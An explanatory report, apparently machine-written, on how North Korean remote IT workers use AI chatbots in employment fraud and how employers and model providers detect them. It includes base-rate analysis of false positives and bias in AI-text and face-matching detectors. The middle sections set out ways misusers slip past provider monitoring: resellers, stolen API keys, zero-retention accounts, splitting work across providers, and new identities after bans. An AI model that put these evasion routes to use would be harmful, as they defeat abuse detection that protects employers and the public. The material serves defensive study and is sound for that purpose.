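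Layered checks help most when the team must solve a different problem to pass each one. An American who lends an identity, attends the interview, receives the laptop and opens the bank account can get a team past four checks at once. The employer must then rely on evidence of who does the work: the remote-control hardware, differences between the person in meetings and the person in the chat, and the reaction to an unplanned call. The FBI's emphasis on checks during employment therefore makes sense, although the FBI has published no figures on how well the whole approach works.

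### How Nisos confirmed its suspicion

When an applicant approached Nisos in June 2025, the company had an unusual chance to follow up weak signs of fraud until it found stronger ones. In the application, besides the copied job description and the internet phone number, Nisos noticed that the email address had never appeared in a data breach, which is odd for someone with a decade of professional life online. This proved little, since a cautious person might open a new address for a job search, but the three conflicting résumés were harder to explain innocently.

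Jared Hudson, the company's chief technology officer, conducted the first interview with the candidate, whom NBC News' *He was a perfect hire* calls Jo. Hudson told NBC News that Jo took unusually long pauses and sounded like a politician reading from a teleprompter. This behavior suggested AI help but not a false identity.

The "Hurricane George" question in the second interview tested whether Jo lived in Florida. According to both Nisos' research report and NBC's report, the interviewer presented the storm as recent, though the company's accounts differ on this. A resident would have known that no hurricane had just hit, but Jo went along with it. The question was good because it tested his claimed home rather than his technical knowledge, though a chatbot with access to current news could now warn a candidate about the trap.

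An ordinary employer could have stopped after that interview, because it had ample reason to reject the application and didn't need to know the candidate's nationality. Nisos wanted to know more, so about two weeks later it offered him a $5,000 retainer. He supplied a bank account in Missouri and the unexpected delivery address in Florida. Nisos also sent him documents that recorded his IP address when he opened them, and the address showed a connection through Astrill.

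Nisos told the FBI before sending the monitored laptop in early August. The laptop revealed a laptop farm, which confirmed that Jo was part of an organised fraud. Nisos found the link to North Korea after Jo signed in to his team's messaging system on the laptop. It could then read the team's applications, interview schedules and arrangements for giving one another references. Jo's email account also showed a connection from near Shanghai.

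After about three months, Nisos still called Jo a "suspected" North Korean operative. It had overwhelming evidence of fraud, but its evidence of his nationality was based on the team's methods, connections and organisation. In September, Jo sent the laptop back from a different house in Florida. By then, Nisos' chief executive, Ryan LaSalle, had begun calling the other companies where the team had jobs. LaSalle told NBC News that most of them didn't know about the fraud, even those with strong security teams.

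## What can a model provider see?

Nisos had the candidate's face on video, a delivery address and eventually a monitored laptop. A model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic normally has none of these, but it receives what its users type and upload, including drafts and questions that an employer never sees. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) points out that people running an operation often use a chatbot for several tasks at once, so the provider can sometimes connect activities that look unrelated to other observers.

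### What reaches the provider

A provider has some evidence before the user enters a prompt. Opening an account takes an email address and sometimes a phone number, and investigators may already know one of them. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI said that someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware. Paid accounts, unlike free ones, also require a card, which may carry a different name or appear on many other accounts.

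Each connection has an IP address, which gives a rough location unless the user hides it with a VPN. The browser also normally identifies itself and the operating system. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, where many of the North Korean workers live. A worker there who wants to use Claude has to disguise their location or go through someone else.

Many people with no link to North Korea do the same. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes services that open thousands of accounts to sell such access. In one 30-day sweep of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

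Prompts and uploaded files contain much more detail. A user may paste in a job advertisement, submit code with an employer's name in it, or upload a résumé, as users did in OpenAI's June 2025 case. Files can also contain details the user forgot to remove. Iranian propaganda teams used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, but Anthropic found their institutions' branding in the footers of their documents. The operators also repeatedly mentioned their locations and roles in conversation.

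Timing is weaker evidence. OpenAI found that a group of Korean-speaking malware developers was active at hours that fitted the time zones of China and the Korean peninsula, and that many of their accounts were active only in narrow periods. But South Korea and Japan share North Korea's time zone, and a worker with an American job may work American hours. The spacing of messages may be more informative. Interview questions that arrive a minute or two apart suggest a live call, although a candidate practising with a friend could produce the same pattern.

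A provider can also check whether accounts share an IP address, a payment card, an uploaded file or the wording of a long prompt. If several accounts sent the fixed prompt that McKenzie's cell used for employment histories, that would be useful evidence of a link between them, unless the cell had copied the prompt from a public website.

### Why a single request reveals little

Anthropic illustrated its 2025 case study of the IT workers with simulated prompts about building a persona. In separate prompts, the user asks whether the University of Manchester has computer science, which country the name Isabella Martinez comes from, and for an example of an Australian phone number. For legitimate reasons, a school leaver could ask the first question, a novelist the second and a software tester the third.

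In another simulated prompt, the user asks for a summary of their background, which includes a master's degree in software engineering from Manchester. Neither Manchester prompt would look odd alone, but if one person sent both, the contradiction would be hard to explain innocently, because a graduate would know whether the university taught the subject.

The table applies the same reasoning to other requests like those OpenAI and Anthropic reported. The combinations are illustrations, not rules that either company has published.

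| Request | Ordinary reason | Combination that would justify a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Tailor a résumé to an advertisement | Looking for a job | One account does this for several named people with overlapping careers |
| Explain a basic feature of a programming tool | Learning on the job | The user's résumé claims ten years with that tool |
| Describe a town | Planning a move or a trip | The user's résumé gives it as their home town |
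| Answer a technical interview question | Practice | Questions arrive quickly, for candidates with different names |
| Explain a login from abroad to a manager | Working on holiday without permission | The user has also asked how to make a company laptop seem to be at home |

Requests from different stages of a job, made for the same persona, are together stronger evidence of fraud than a large number of résumés. Some combinations of requests have honest explanations, since a careers adviser writes résumés for many people and a family may share an account. But a careers adviser has little reason to ask for excuses about a foreign login.

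Providers also face this problem in other kinds of misuse. A purchasing manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods that Europe restricts. Anthropic called the requests "individually mundane", but briefings for the manager's director described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

Internal messages, such as the contractors' questions about pay in OpenAI's June 2025 case, can reveal more than a résumé because the team has less reason to disguise what it is doing when writing to its own members.

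Sometimes even a whole conversation looks innocent. A Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented characters on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and that nobody could see the deception or the charges from any single exchange.

A provider cannot detect fraud reliably by keywords alone, because a filter that flagged every conversation about fake jobs could catch many jobseekers worried about scams. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out.

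### From a suspicious account to a ban

Providers don't publish their full detection methods, but their case studies show the main steps. The simplest is to compare sign-up details and connections with indicators from earlier investigations. This doesn't require judging the user's prompts, and it can work before the user has sent any.

Anthropic's best example involves the Contagious Interview hackers, who pose as employers to infect job seekers' computers. On 22 October 2024 they created four Claude accounts, using IP addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic says its automated system immediately banned two of the accounts. The hackers then abandoned the other two without sending a prompt.

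Anthropic's system stopped two of the hackers' accounts, and the hackers chose not to use the others. That was a good result for Anthropic, but less complete than its summary, which says the company detected and banned the hackers before they sent any prompts. The hackers also carried on elsewhere, developing new malware and compromising more than 140 victims, according to outside research that Anthropic cites. The case shows that matching indicators at sign-up can stop some North Korean users, but it doesn't show that the method has caught an IT worker. The method would miss one who signed up with a new email address and an unfamiliar connection.

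Classifiers can look for misuse that matches no known indicator. A classifier is a program, often an AI model itself, that scores text or behaviour for signs of a particular kind of misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models that block requests for prohibited work such as developing ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until they pay. Anthropic couldn't block requests for tailored résumés without turning away ordinary jobseekers. A useful classifier for employment fraud would probably have to score an account's activity over time.

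A ransom note is much easier to recognise from its text than a fraudulent developer's request for help with a web page. Anthropic's responses to two of its 2025 cases reflect this difference. After finding a criminal who used Claude to extort companies, Anthropic began developing a classifier for that kind of activity. After the IT worker case, it improved its tools for collecting indicators and comparing them with activity on its service.

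Once a provider has identified one suspicious account, investigators can look for others connected to it. For example, Anthropic linked 29 Claude accounts to the same operation, in which one person in Bangladesh rotated through them to produce fake political news. Grouping accounts this way can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single account, such as an operator writing each persona's résumé from a different account.

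A connection between accounts doesn't mean that all of them contain misuse. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team developing software for armed drones, and the team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. An IT worker team could leave a similar record, with a few accounts used to invent personas and many used only for routine programming.

Human investigators then have to interpret the evidence. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or investigators found them. They gave each account a risk score based on the user's apparent intent and skill, signs of evasion, the help the model could give and the potential harm. The score drew on classifiers and on indicators from inside and outside the company.

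The number of different hacking techniques a user asked about correlated only weakly with that score (0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The study covered hacking, and nobody has published a similar one for employment fraud, but the result gives reason to doubt that just counting a user's suspicious requests would identify the most serious cases.

Investigators may be confident that an account is being used for fraud without knowing who is behind it. OpenAI prohibits the use of its models' output for fraud or scams, so it could ban the employment accounts without establishing that the users were North Korean. Attribution based on one kind of behaviour can easily be wrong. For example, a Russian-speaking malware developer whom OpenAI banned in 2025 had also used ChatGPT to automate job applications.

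A provider can also ask for proof of identity before deciding on a ban. Anthropic says it can require this when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail the check. The check could stop someone who has only an invented name, but it would be less effective against a team whose facilitator is willing to show a genuine document and take a selfie.

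### How providers found the IT workers

Anthropic started its investigation of the workers from public reporting, then found more accounts through private exchanges with other organisations. It doesn't name those organisations or explain which details produced the matches.

The case shows that prompts can add a great deal to an existing investigation, but not that they would have been enough to start one. Anthropic's investigators already had reason to suspect these users when they examined the prompts. Without that lead, a reviewer might have assumed that someone asking how to use Outlook was new to office work.

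OpenAI doesn't explain how it first noticed the accounts in either its February or June 2025 case. It may have used its own detection systems, a tip or both.

In June, OpenAI argued that the operators had probably built AI into every step to work faster, but that this had "increased their exposure". An employer might see only a polished résumé, while OpenAI could see the same people drafting an advertisement for a laptop host. OpenAI says this let it share information about each stage with companies and authorities that could use it.

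The argument is convincing as long as a team keeps its work in accounts that the provider can connect. The Korean-speaking malware developers tended to use each account for one kind of task. If an IT worker team did the same, each account would reveal less, and OpenAI would have to link the accounts to see the whole operation. The extra visibility also helps only if someone notices the activity. OpenAI's case studies don't include how long the users had been active before OpenAI banned them, so it is unclear how quickly this visibility led to detection.

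Providers sometimes find other kinds of misuse without a tip. Anthropic discovered a Russian-speaking malware developer with Clio, an automated tool for analysing usage that is designed to protect users' privacy. In another case, a classifier blocked a request about a dangerous virus, which led Anthropic to a platform serving dozens of scientists. These cases make it plausible that providers could detect fraudulent IT workers without a tip, though both involved work that looked more dangerous than an ordinary office job.

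Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, contains no case of North Korean employment fraud. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, and the scheme was no longer new, so the omission doesn't show that the workers had stopped using Claude. Other North Korean groups were still exploiting AI. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports Google's findings about a group that broke into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe.

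### What sharing can add

A provider that bans an account may hold information that another company needs. In one North Korean case, OpenAI banned a small group of users who were debugging code that contained previously unknown web addresses. The users had stored programs at those addresses for later use in attacks. OpenAI removed identifying details and submitted the addresses to an online scanning service. Several security companies' products now reliably detect the programs.

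Providers also receive information from other companies. OpenAI acted on a lead from Meta when it banned a group of accounts that may have belonged to a scam in Cambodia. OpenAI later tipped off Anthropic about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban. The tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan operator who was using Claude to write political posts that looked like spontaneous public comment.

Indicators of employment fraud are harder to share safely than indicators of malware. A security product can block a malicious web address without harming an innocent person, but a persona's name may belong to a victim of identity theft. Payment wallets and internet connections used by several personas are usually safer to share than names, though an IP address can be misleading if it belongs to a VPN with thousands of customers.

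OpenAI shared its findings on the employment cases with "industry peers" and "relevant authorities" but doesn't mention telling employers. Anthropic did contact victims in its investigation of criminals who stole companies' data and demanded ransoms. In that case, the prompts and stolen files could show which companies had been breached. To warn an employer about a worker, a provider would need to know which company had hired the persona, be confident that the job was real and have a legal basis for disclosing what it knew.

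### Where the provider loses sight of the user

Anthropic documents several blind spots in its 2026 cases of hacking, propaganda and other misuse. These blind spots would apply equally to fraudulent IT workers, but no published evidence shows how often these workers benefit from each one.

Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep prompts and answers after processing them. Software can still check each request as it passes through, but investigators can't later compare a month of conversations. This is a particular problem for employment fraud because the evidence is usually in the combination of requests. The platform for scientists used a zero data retention service to hide its users' work. Its developers also used accounts without zero retention, where they openly described the scientists as customers.

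Resellers create a different problem by putting many people behind one account. One relay that Anthropic found served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If several people's work histories appeared in an account like that, they might belong to several honest jobseekers. A fraudulent worker's requests could also be spread across many of the reseller's accounts, with nothing obvious to connect them.

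Companies often connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. Anyone who steals the key can send requests that appear to come from that customer. A politically motivated hacker used stolen keys for a month-long campaign and mixed the requests with the real owners' traffic. A provider might notice a sudden change in what a customer asks for, but it could easily miss small amounts of résumé writing or programming.

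A worker may also reach a model through another firm's product without breaking any rules. A résumé service like those Okta saw the workers use might be built on a large provider's model. The service would hold the sign-up details, while the model provider might receive only the text.

Users may not know which provider receives their requests. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Anthropic received these requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts and had no direct relationship with the people who wrote them.

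When a team uses several AI providers, each one sees only part of the evidence. The dating-app studio used Claude for its characters' conversations, another model to suggest short replies for its human workers and a third to make profile pictures. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT, social media accounts and other tools to pose as law firms and US officials. An IT worker could write a résumé with one model and do the job with another. Each provider would then have a less suspicious record than OpenAI had in June 2025.

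Someone who runs a model on their own computer sends no prompts to a provider. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude to develop the platform further, but it didn't affect the version already in use. Writing résumés and workplace emails is much simpler, so a local model could probably do much of it.

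Users can also get around bans quickly. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the scientists' platform in May 2026, the platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks the developers were using new subscriptions under new identities. IT worker teams are well prepared to do the same because they already create identities as part of their work. A ban still slows them down and may interrupt a job. If a returning user keeps an old email address or payment card, the provider has another chance to link them to the banned account.

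### What the provider and the employer each miss

Even when a provider can read every prompt, it usually can't follow the operation after the text leaves its service. It can sometimes find public material, as OpenAI did when it identified some of the February users' content on LinkedIn. But applicants send most résumés privately, and the prompts seldom prove that a job is real.

An employer knows that the job is real but rarely sees the prompts. The cover stories in OpenAI's February case show how a provider's evidence could complement an employer's. Users asked ChatGPT for reasons to avoid video calls and for ways to explain irregular hours and logins from unauthorised countries. The employer would see the foreign login and hear a plausible excuse, while OpenAI would see the request for the excuse but have no way to check the login.

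| Stage | Provider may see | Provider usually misses | Employer may see | Employer usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a persona | Drafts of several careers, questions about names and towns | Whether the name belongs to a real person | One finished résumé and its documents | The other personas |
| Applying | The job advertisement and drafts of the cover letter | Whether anyone sent the application | The application and those of other candidates | Who or what wrote it |
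| Interview | Questions typed or pasted in, and how quickly they arrive | The face and voice of the person on the call | Pauses, eye movements and mismatched documents | The text on the candidate's screen |
| Receiving the laptop | Questions about remote access, drafts of advertisements for hosts | The delivery address and the machine itself | The address, attached devices and connections | How the team recruited the host |
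| Daily work | Code and messages that the user submits | Whether the job is real, and any work done without the model | Finished work, meetings and logins | How much help the worker needed, and from whom |
| Explaining a problem | A request for a believable excuse | Whether the problem happened | The problem and the excuse | That the worker asked a chatbot to invent it |
| Payment | Contractors' messages about their share | The salary and where it goes | The payroll account | What happens to the money afterwards |

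## How often would detection accuse an honest person?

A detection test's sensitivity is the share of fraudulent people it flags, so a test with 95% sensitivity misses one in twenty. Its false-positive rate is the share of honest people it flags. An employer looking at a flagged applicant also needs to know the share of flags that are correct, which depends on both the test and the base rate, the share of applicants who are fraudulent.

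### Screening job applicants

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 applicant in 500 is fraudulent, and a test catches 95% of fraudulent applicants but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 applicants, 200 are fraudulent, and the test flags 190 of them. It also flags 998 of the 99,800 honest applicants, so only about 16% of the 1,188 flags are correct. An employer who rejected everyone flagged would turn away about five honest people for each fraudulent one.

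The base rate is uncertain, and companies that sell screening tools report very different figures. Pindrop found that about 1 in 47 applicants it reviewed in 2026 showed signs of a possible North Korean connection, compared with 1 in 343 a year earlier. It said these were its own observations, not industry-wide measurements. *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Endorsed, a start-up that checks applicants' identities, estimated that 47% of recent applications for remote IT jobs in the United States had patterns it associates with North Korean fraud.

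Both companies counted suspicious applicants or applications, and some of the people flagged were probably honest. A test with a false-positive rate of 2% would flag about 1 applicant in 50 even if none were fraudulent. If Pindrop's screening had the error rates assumed above, its figure of 1 in 47 would mean about 1 applicant in 83 was fraudulent. Endorsed's figure was only 11% in the third quarter of 2024. If Endorsed used the same test throughout, a constant error rate can't explain the rise. But honest applicants may have begun to look more suspicious as more of them used AI to write their résumés.

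### Searching a provider's accounts

A model provider has far more people to check. Suppose it has 1 billion users, 10,000 of whom are fraudulent, and its test flags 90% of the fraudulent users and 0.1% of the honest ones. The test would produce 9,000 correct flags and about a million false ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million for half the flags to be correct, and to about 1 in a million for nine in ten to be correct.

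The assumed number of fraudulent users may be too high. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counted only 1,000 to 2,000 workers overseas, though each can open several accounts. If there were fewer fraudulent users, an even larger share of the people flagged would be honest.

The provider can reduce false flags with the same test by checking only accounts it already has reason to suspect. Suppose a tip leads investigators to 10,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The test would correctly flag 900 accounts and wrongly flag 9. Anthropic's investigation of the IT workers had this advantage because it began with public reporting.

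The table shows what share of flags would be correct at different base rates if a test caught 95% of the fraud.

| False-positive rate | 1 in 47 fraudulent | 1 in 500 fraudulent | 1 in 100,000 fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 4% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 67% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 66% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | More than 99% | 95% | 9% |

### Combining several signals

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal points to fraud. It is the share of fraudulent people who show the signal, divided by the share of honest people who do. If 40% of fraudulent applicants use a VPN and 4% of honest ones do, the ratio is 10. To combine signals, an investigator multiplies the odds of fraud before any test by each signal's ratio.

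If 1 applicant in 500 is fraudulent, the starting odds of fraud are 1 to 499. Suppose an applicant shows three independent signals with likelihood ratios of 10, 8 and 5. The first raises the odds to 10 to 499, a probability of about 2%. The second raises them to 80 to 499, or about 14%, and the third to 400 to 499, or about 44%. Any one of these signals alone would give a probability of no more than about 2%.

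The multiplication works only if the signals are independent among honest people and among fraudulent people. Within each group, people who show one signal must be no more likely than others to show the next. A VPN and a foreign IP address are not independent, because the VPN often causes the foreign address.

Suppose that 4% of honest applicants use a VPN and 5% seem to connect from abroad. If the two signals were independent, only 0.2% of honest applicants would show both. But if every VPN user seems to connect from abroad, 4% show both, twenty times as many. Suppose also that the 40% of fraudulent applicants who use a VPN are the same 40% who seem to connect from abroad. The two signals together then have a likelihood ratio of 10 instead of 80, because the foreign address adds no information beyond the VPN. With the third signal, the probability of fraud is about 9%, instead of the 44%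 calculated by assuming independence.

Other signals can share an innocent cause too. The July 2026 alert on the FBI's website lists several accounts on one IP address and one account on several IP addresses as warning signs, and a popular VPN can produce both. Someone who has just moved to another country may have a new phone number, a new bank account and a changed delivery address. An employer who treated these as three separate warnings would greatly overestimate the risk.

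A match with a known indicator can be much stronger evidence. Suppose 20% of the provider's fraudulent users still use a payment wallet that investigators have tied to the scheme, and one honest user in a million matches by accident, which gives a likelihood ratio of 200,000. A search of the billion users would flag 2,000 fraudulent accounts and about 1,000 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be fraudulent. It would miss the other 8,000 fraudulent users. Other indicators, such as a VPN's IP address or a stolen name, are much less precise.

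### Who gets flagged by mistake

In its October 2026 notice, the FBI warned about false positives and advised companies to calibrate detection carefully, keep adjusting it as results come in, and not rely solely on name filters.

Name filters work badly because the workers choose names that many honest people have. Gerut reports that Sai, Michael, David and Kevin were popular first names in the applications that Endorsed flagged. If a name is equally common among personas and honest applicants, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it provides no evidence.

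Home states are only slightly more informative. Texas accounted for 26.5% of the flagged applications, but about 9% of Americans live there. If all the flagged applicants were fraudulent and honest applicants were spread across the country like the population, fraudulent applicants would be about three times as likely as honest ones to claim to live in Texas. Such a claim would then raise the probability of fraud from 0.2% to about 0.6%. Endorsed's chief executive, David Head, said that even several such traits should never make an applicant seem suspicious on their own.

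Honest applicants of East Asian descent can come under suspicion because they have a Korean or other East Asian name, or because they have an English name that seems not to match their appearance. An interviewer named Kim told Korea Daily that his first hint of a problem was that candidates called Steven Smith, Jeremy Pierce and Rodney Gilyard appeared to be Asian. He held back because he didn't want to be accused of racial profiling. Many people of Asian descent have such names through adoption, marriage or a parent. Comparing each candidate with the photograph on an ID would have been fairer and more informative than judging whether their name matched their appearance. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) warns that careless changes to hiring checks can also break employment law.

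Recent immigrants can resemble a new persona in other ways. Fortune (2025) describes a suspicious applicant called Anthony whose email address and phone number had been linked to his name for only a few weeks. The same could be true of someone who has just arrived in the country, and their former employers may be hard to reach. Travellers and VPN users can trigger location checks every time they log in.

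An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose recent immigrants make up 5% of honest applicants, and a test wrongly flags 10% of them but only 0.5% of the rest. The overall rate is about 1%, yet immigrants receive about half of the false flags. Errors can also recur for the same person across applications. If 100 employers use the same test, an honest applicant with a short digital history may fail it 100 times, while most other applicants never do.

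### Errors in AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Even a perfect detector would be a poor test for identity fraud, because many honest applicants use chatbots. If 90% of fraudulent applicants and 60% of honest ones wrote their applications with AI, a correct detection would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and would raise the probability of fraud from 0.2% to 0.3%. A model provider has even less use for a detector because, unless the customer has zero data retention, it already has a record of what its model wrote.

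Early detectors were especially unreliable for people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes an experiment, first published in 2023, that tested seven popular detectors. They misclassified more than half of the English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven got wrong had more predictable wording, which detectors often treat as a sign of AI.

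A newer study, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic texts that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. The researchers treated all the texts as human-written because most predate ChatGPT. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector.

Park and colleagues also tested the same texts after native speakers had professionally edited them. The editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, so good English doesn't reliably protect an honest writer from being flagged. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't show how much more often non-native writers are flagged.

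The best commercial detectors make far fewer false accusations. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram was the only tool tested that could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. The roughly 2,000 human-written passages in the test included résumés, according to Chicago Booth. The open-source alternative misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

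Pangram's false-positive rate was even lower in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), where it wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts (0.02%). But it missed about 27% to 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field.

Those low rates apply to text written without AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) covers abstracts that people wrote themselves and then had AI lightly edit. Pangram flagged 64–80% of these, and GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 38–49%. This result is probably more relevant to hiring, because an honest applicant with imperfect English has good reason to ask a chatbot to correct a cover letter. A flag on that letter may correctly indicate AI use, but an employer would be wrong to conclude that the applicant is an impostor.

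Employers can also raise the error rate through how they use a detector. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely flagged university application essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false-positive rate per essay rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts as flags. Each applicant's risk was higher than the per-essay rate because every essay was another chance for an error. An employer would increase an honest applicant's risk in the same way by testing a résumé, a cover letter and five written answers, then treating any flag as a failure.

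The evidence about particular groups is uneven. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes anecdotal reports that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI. It also includes a reply from Turnitin, which makes detection software for schools, that its tool is significantly biased against non-native speakers only in texts shorter than 300 words. Answers on job application forms are often shorter than that, so the bias could still affect jobseekers. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that non-native speakers of Czech wrote less predictable essays than native speakers did, so the usual explanation for the bias, that non-native speakers write more predictably, doesn't hold in every language.

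### Errors in face and identity checks

Face matching can wrongly implicate an honest person in two ways. Software that compares a selfie with the person's own ID may fail to match the two faces, an error called a false non-match. Software that searches a collection of known fraudsters' photographs may match an innocent applicant to one of them, an error called a false match. Which error matters more depends on what the software is for, according to *FRTE Demographics* from NIST, the US standards institute that tests face-recognition software.

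Remote identity checks reject many genuine people. The US General Services Administration tested five commercial products that compare a selfie with an ID. *A large-scale study of performance and equity* (2024) reports that one product rejected about 10.5% of genuine users, with no clear difference between demographic groups. Another rejected Black users and people with darker skin more often, and a third worked better for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that one product rejected more than half of genuine users.

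A failed check isn't proof of fraud. If 1 applicant in 500 were fraudulent, and the product that wrongly rejects 10.5% of honest people caught 95% of the fraudulent ones, fewer than 2% of the people it rejected would be fraudulent.

In more recent tests by the Department of Homeland Security, error rates varied widely between products. Biometric Update reports that three of the 16 systems for matching a selfie to an ID rejected more than half of genuine users, while one vendor reported an error rate below 0.08%. It also reports that eight of the 18 liveness checks rejected more than 5% of real people, the department's limit. The liveness results are a rough guide to tools that look for fake faces in interviews, though interviews add poor lighting and unstable connections.

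False non-matches depend heavily on picture quality. NIST says quality can suffer, for example, when a camera underexposes people with dark skin or isn't adjusted for someone very tall or short. An employer could avoid some of these errors by letting the applicant try again in better light.

False-match rates differ between demographic groups even when the photographs are good. In 2019, NIST found higher rates for East Asian and African faces, though some Chinese algorithms had higher rates for European faces. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) tested a commercial forensic system on real photographs. The system's false-match rate for Indian faces was 2.5 times the median, compared with 2.1 times for Southeast Asian faces, 1.2 times for East Asian faces and 0.3 times for White faces.

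Geradts also examined the effect of using one formula to convert every face-match score into a likelihood ratio. In two collections of real photographs, this made the evidence seem too strong for Indian faces and too weak for White faces, compared with the average group. For Asian faces, the ratios were about 1.4 times too high in one collection and about a quarter too low in the other. Investigators therefore can't safely assume that the same score is equally strong evidence for everyone, or correct for the difference with one fixed adjustment.

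Comparing applicants with photographs of suspected North Korean workers would create another problem for East Asian applicants. Most of the faces would be East Asian, so an honest East Asian applicant would be compared with many more similar-looking people than a White applicant would. In the Homeland Security selfie test, the median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the person on the ID. The East Asian applicant would therefore be more likely to be falsely matched, even if the software were equally accurate for both groups.

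### What a second check would need to do

A false flag does less harm if it leads only to another check. In the employer example, the first test flags 190 fraudulent applicants and 998 honest ones. If a second, independent check identified 90% of those fraudulent applicants and wrongly failed 5% of the honest ones, it would leave 171 correct accusations and about 50 false ones, so 77% would be correct. However, 29 of the 200 fraudulent applicants would get through instead of 10.

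The second check has to produce new evidence. A reviewer who sees only the VPN, the foreign address and the new phone number will probably repeat the test's mistake. An unscheduled video call could provide some, as could calling a former employer on a number the applicant didn't supply.

Employers may have little reason to investigate a flag before hiring someone. If hundreds of people have applied, a recruiter can send the flagged applicant a standard rejection and move on to the next résumé. The applicant never learns of the suspicion and so can't appeal. To ensure that a flag leads only to a further check, the employer would have to keep the application open until the check is finished. It would also have to tell the applicant what needs explaining, though it could ask for proof of address without revealing every signal it had noticed.

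Human reviewers don't always catch face-recognition software's mistakes. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), 801 untrained people reviewed pairs of faces chosen with four commercial systems. Some pairs showed two different people whom the software would have matched. The reviewers missed fewer than 10% of these false matches at the loosest security setting and more than 20% at the strictest. Stricter settings produce fewer false matches, but the remaining ones are harder for people to spot.

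The reviewers did worse with difficult pairs that showed the same person, correctly accepting only 67%. An honest person appealing against a failed ID check needs a reviewer to recognise such a match. The experiment may overstate the problem, because three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which could have encouraged reviewers to answer "different". Trained examiners would probably do better too. But Edakoth and colleagues didn't tell the reviewers what the software had decided, and a reviewer who knows that it rejected someone may be more inclined to agree.

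A provider's main difficulty is the number of cases. Reviewing the million or so flags in the earlier example for ten minutes each would take about 168,000 hours, or more than 90 full-time staff for a year. If the reviewers upheld 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, the provider would still ban about 50,000 honest users along with 8,100 fraudulent ones. If the provider instead asked every flagged user for identification, and 10.5% of the honest users failed, as with the product in the General Services Administration test, about 105,000 honest users would lose access. A fraud team with a cooperative facilitator might still pass the identification check.

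Companies also need to record what each review finds. An employer that rejects every flagged applicant without investigating never learns which were honest, so its test may seem to work perfectly. Counting successful appeals would reveal some mistakes, but many people won't appeal. It would be better to investigate a random sample of flags thoroughly. Investigating some applicants the test passed would also show how much fraud it misses.

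Victims of identity theft may find an appeal hardest to win. A victim's name, date of birth and identity number may all match a known fraudulent persona because the fraudsters stole them, so sending another copy of the same documents would prove little. An employer could meet the person or ask the issuing agency to confirm the document. A provider that only accepts uploaded documents might be unable to tell the victim from the thief.

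## What does the law require, and what does it allow providers to disclose?

A company that fails to detect a North Korean worker among its employees or customers may break sanctions law without knowing it, but if it wrongly flags an honest person, it may lose a good employee or customer. Other laws limit how the company can look for such workers and whom it can tell about them. American law matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and most of the known employers of these workers are American.

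### Paying a worker unknowingly

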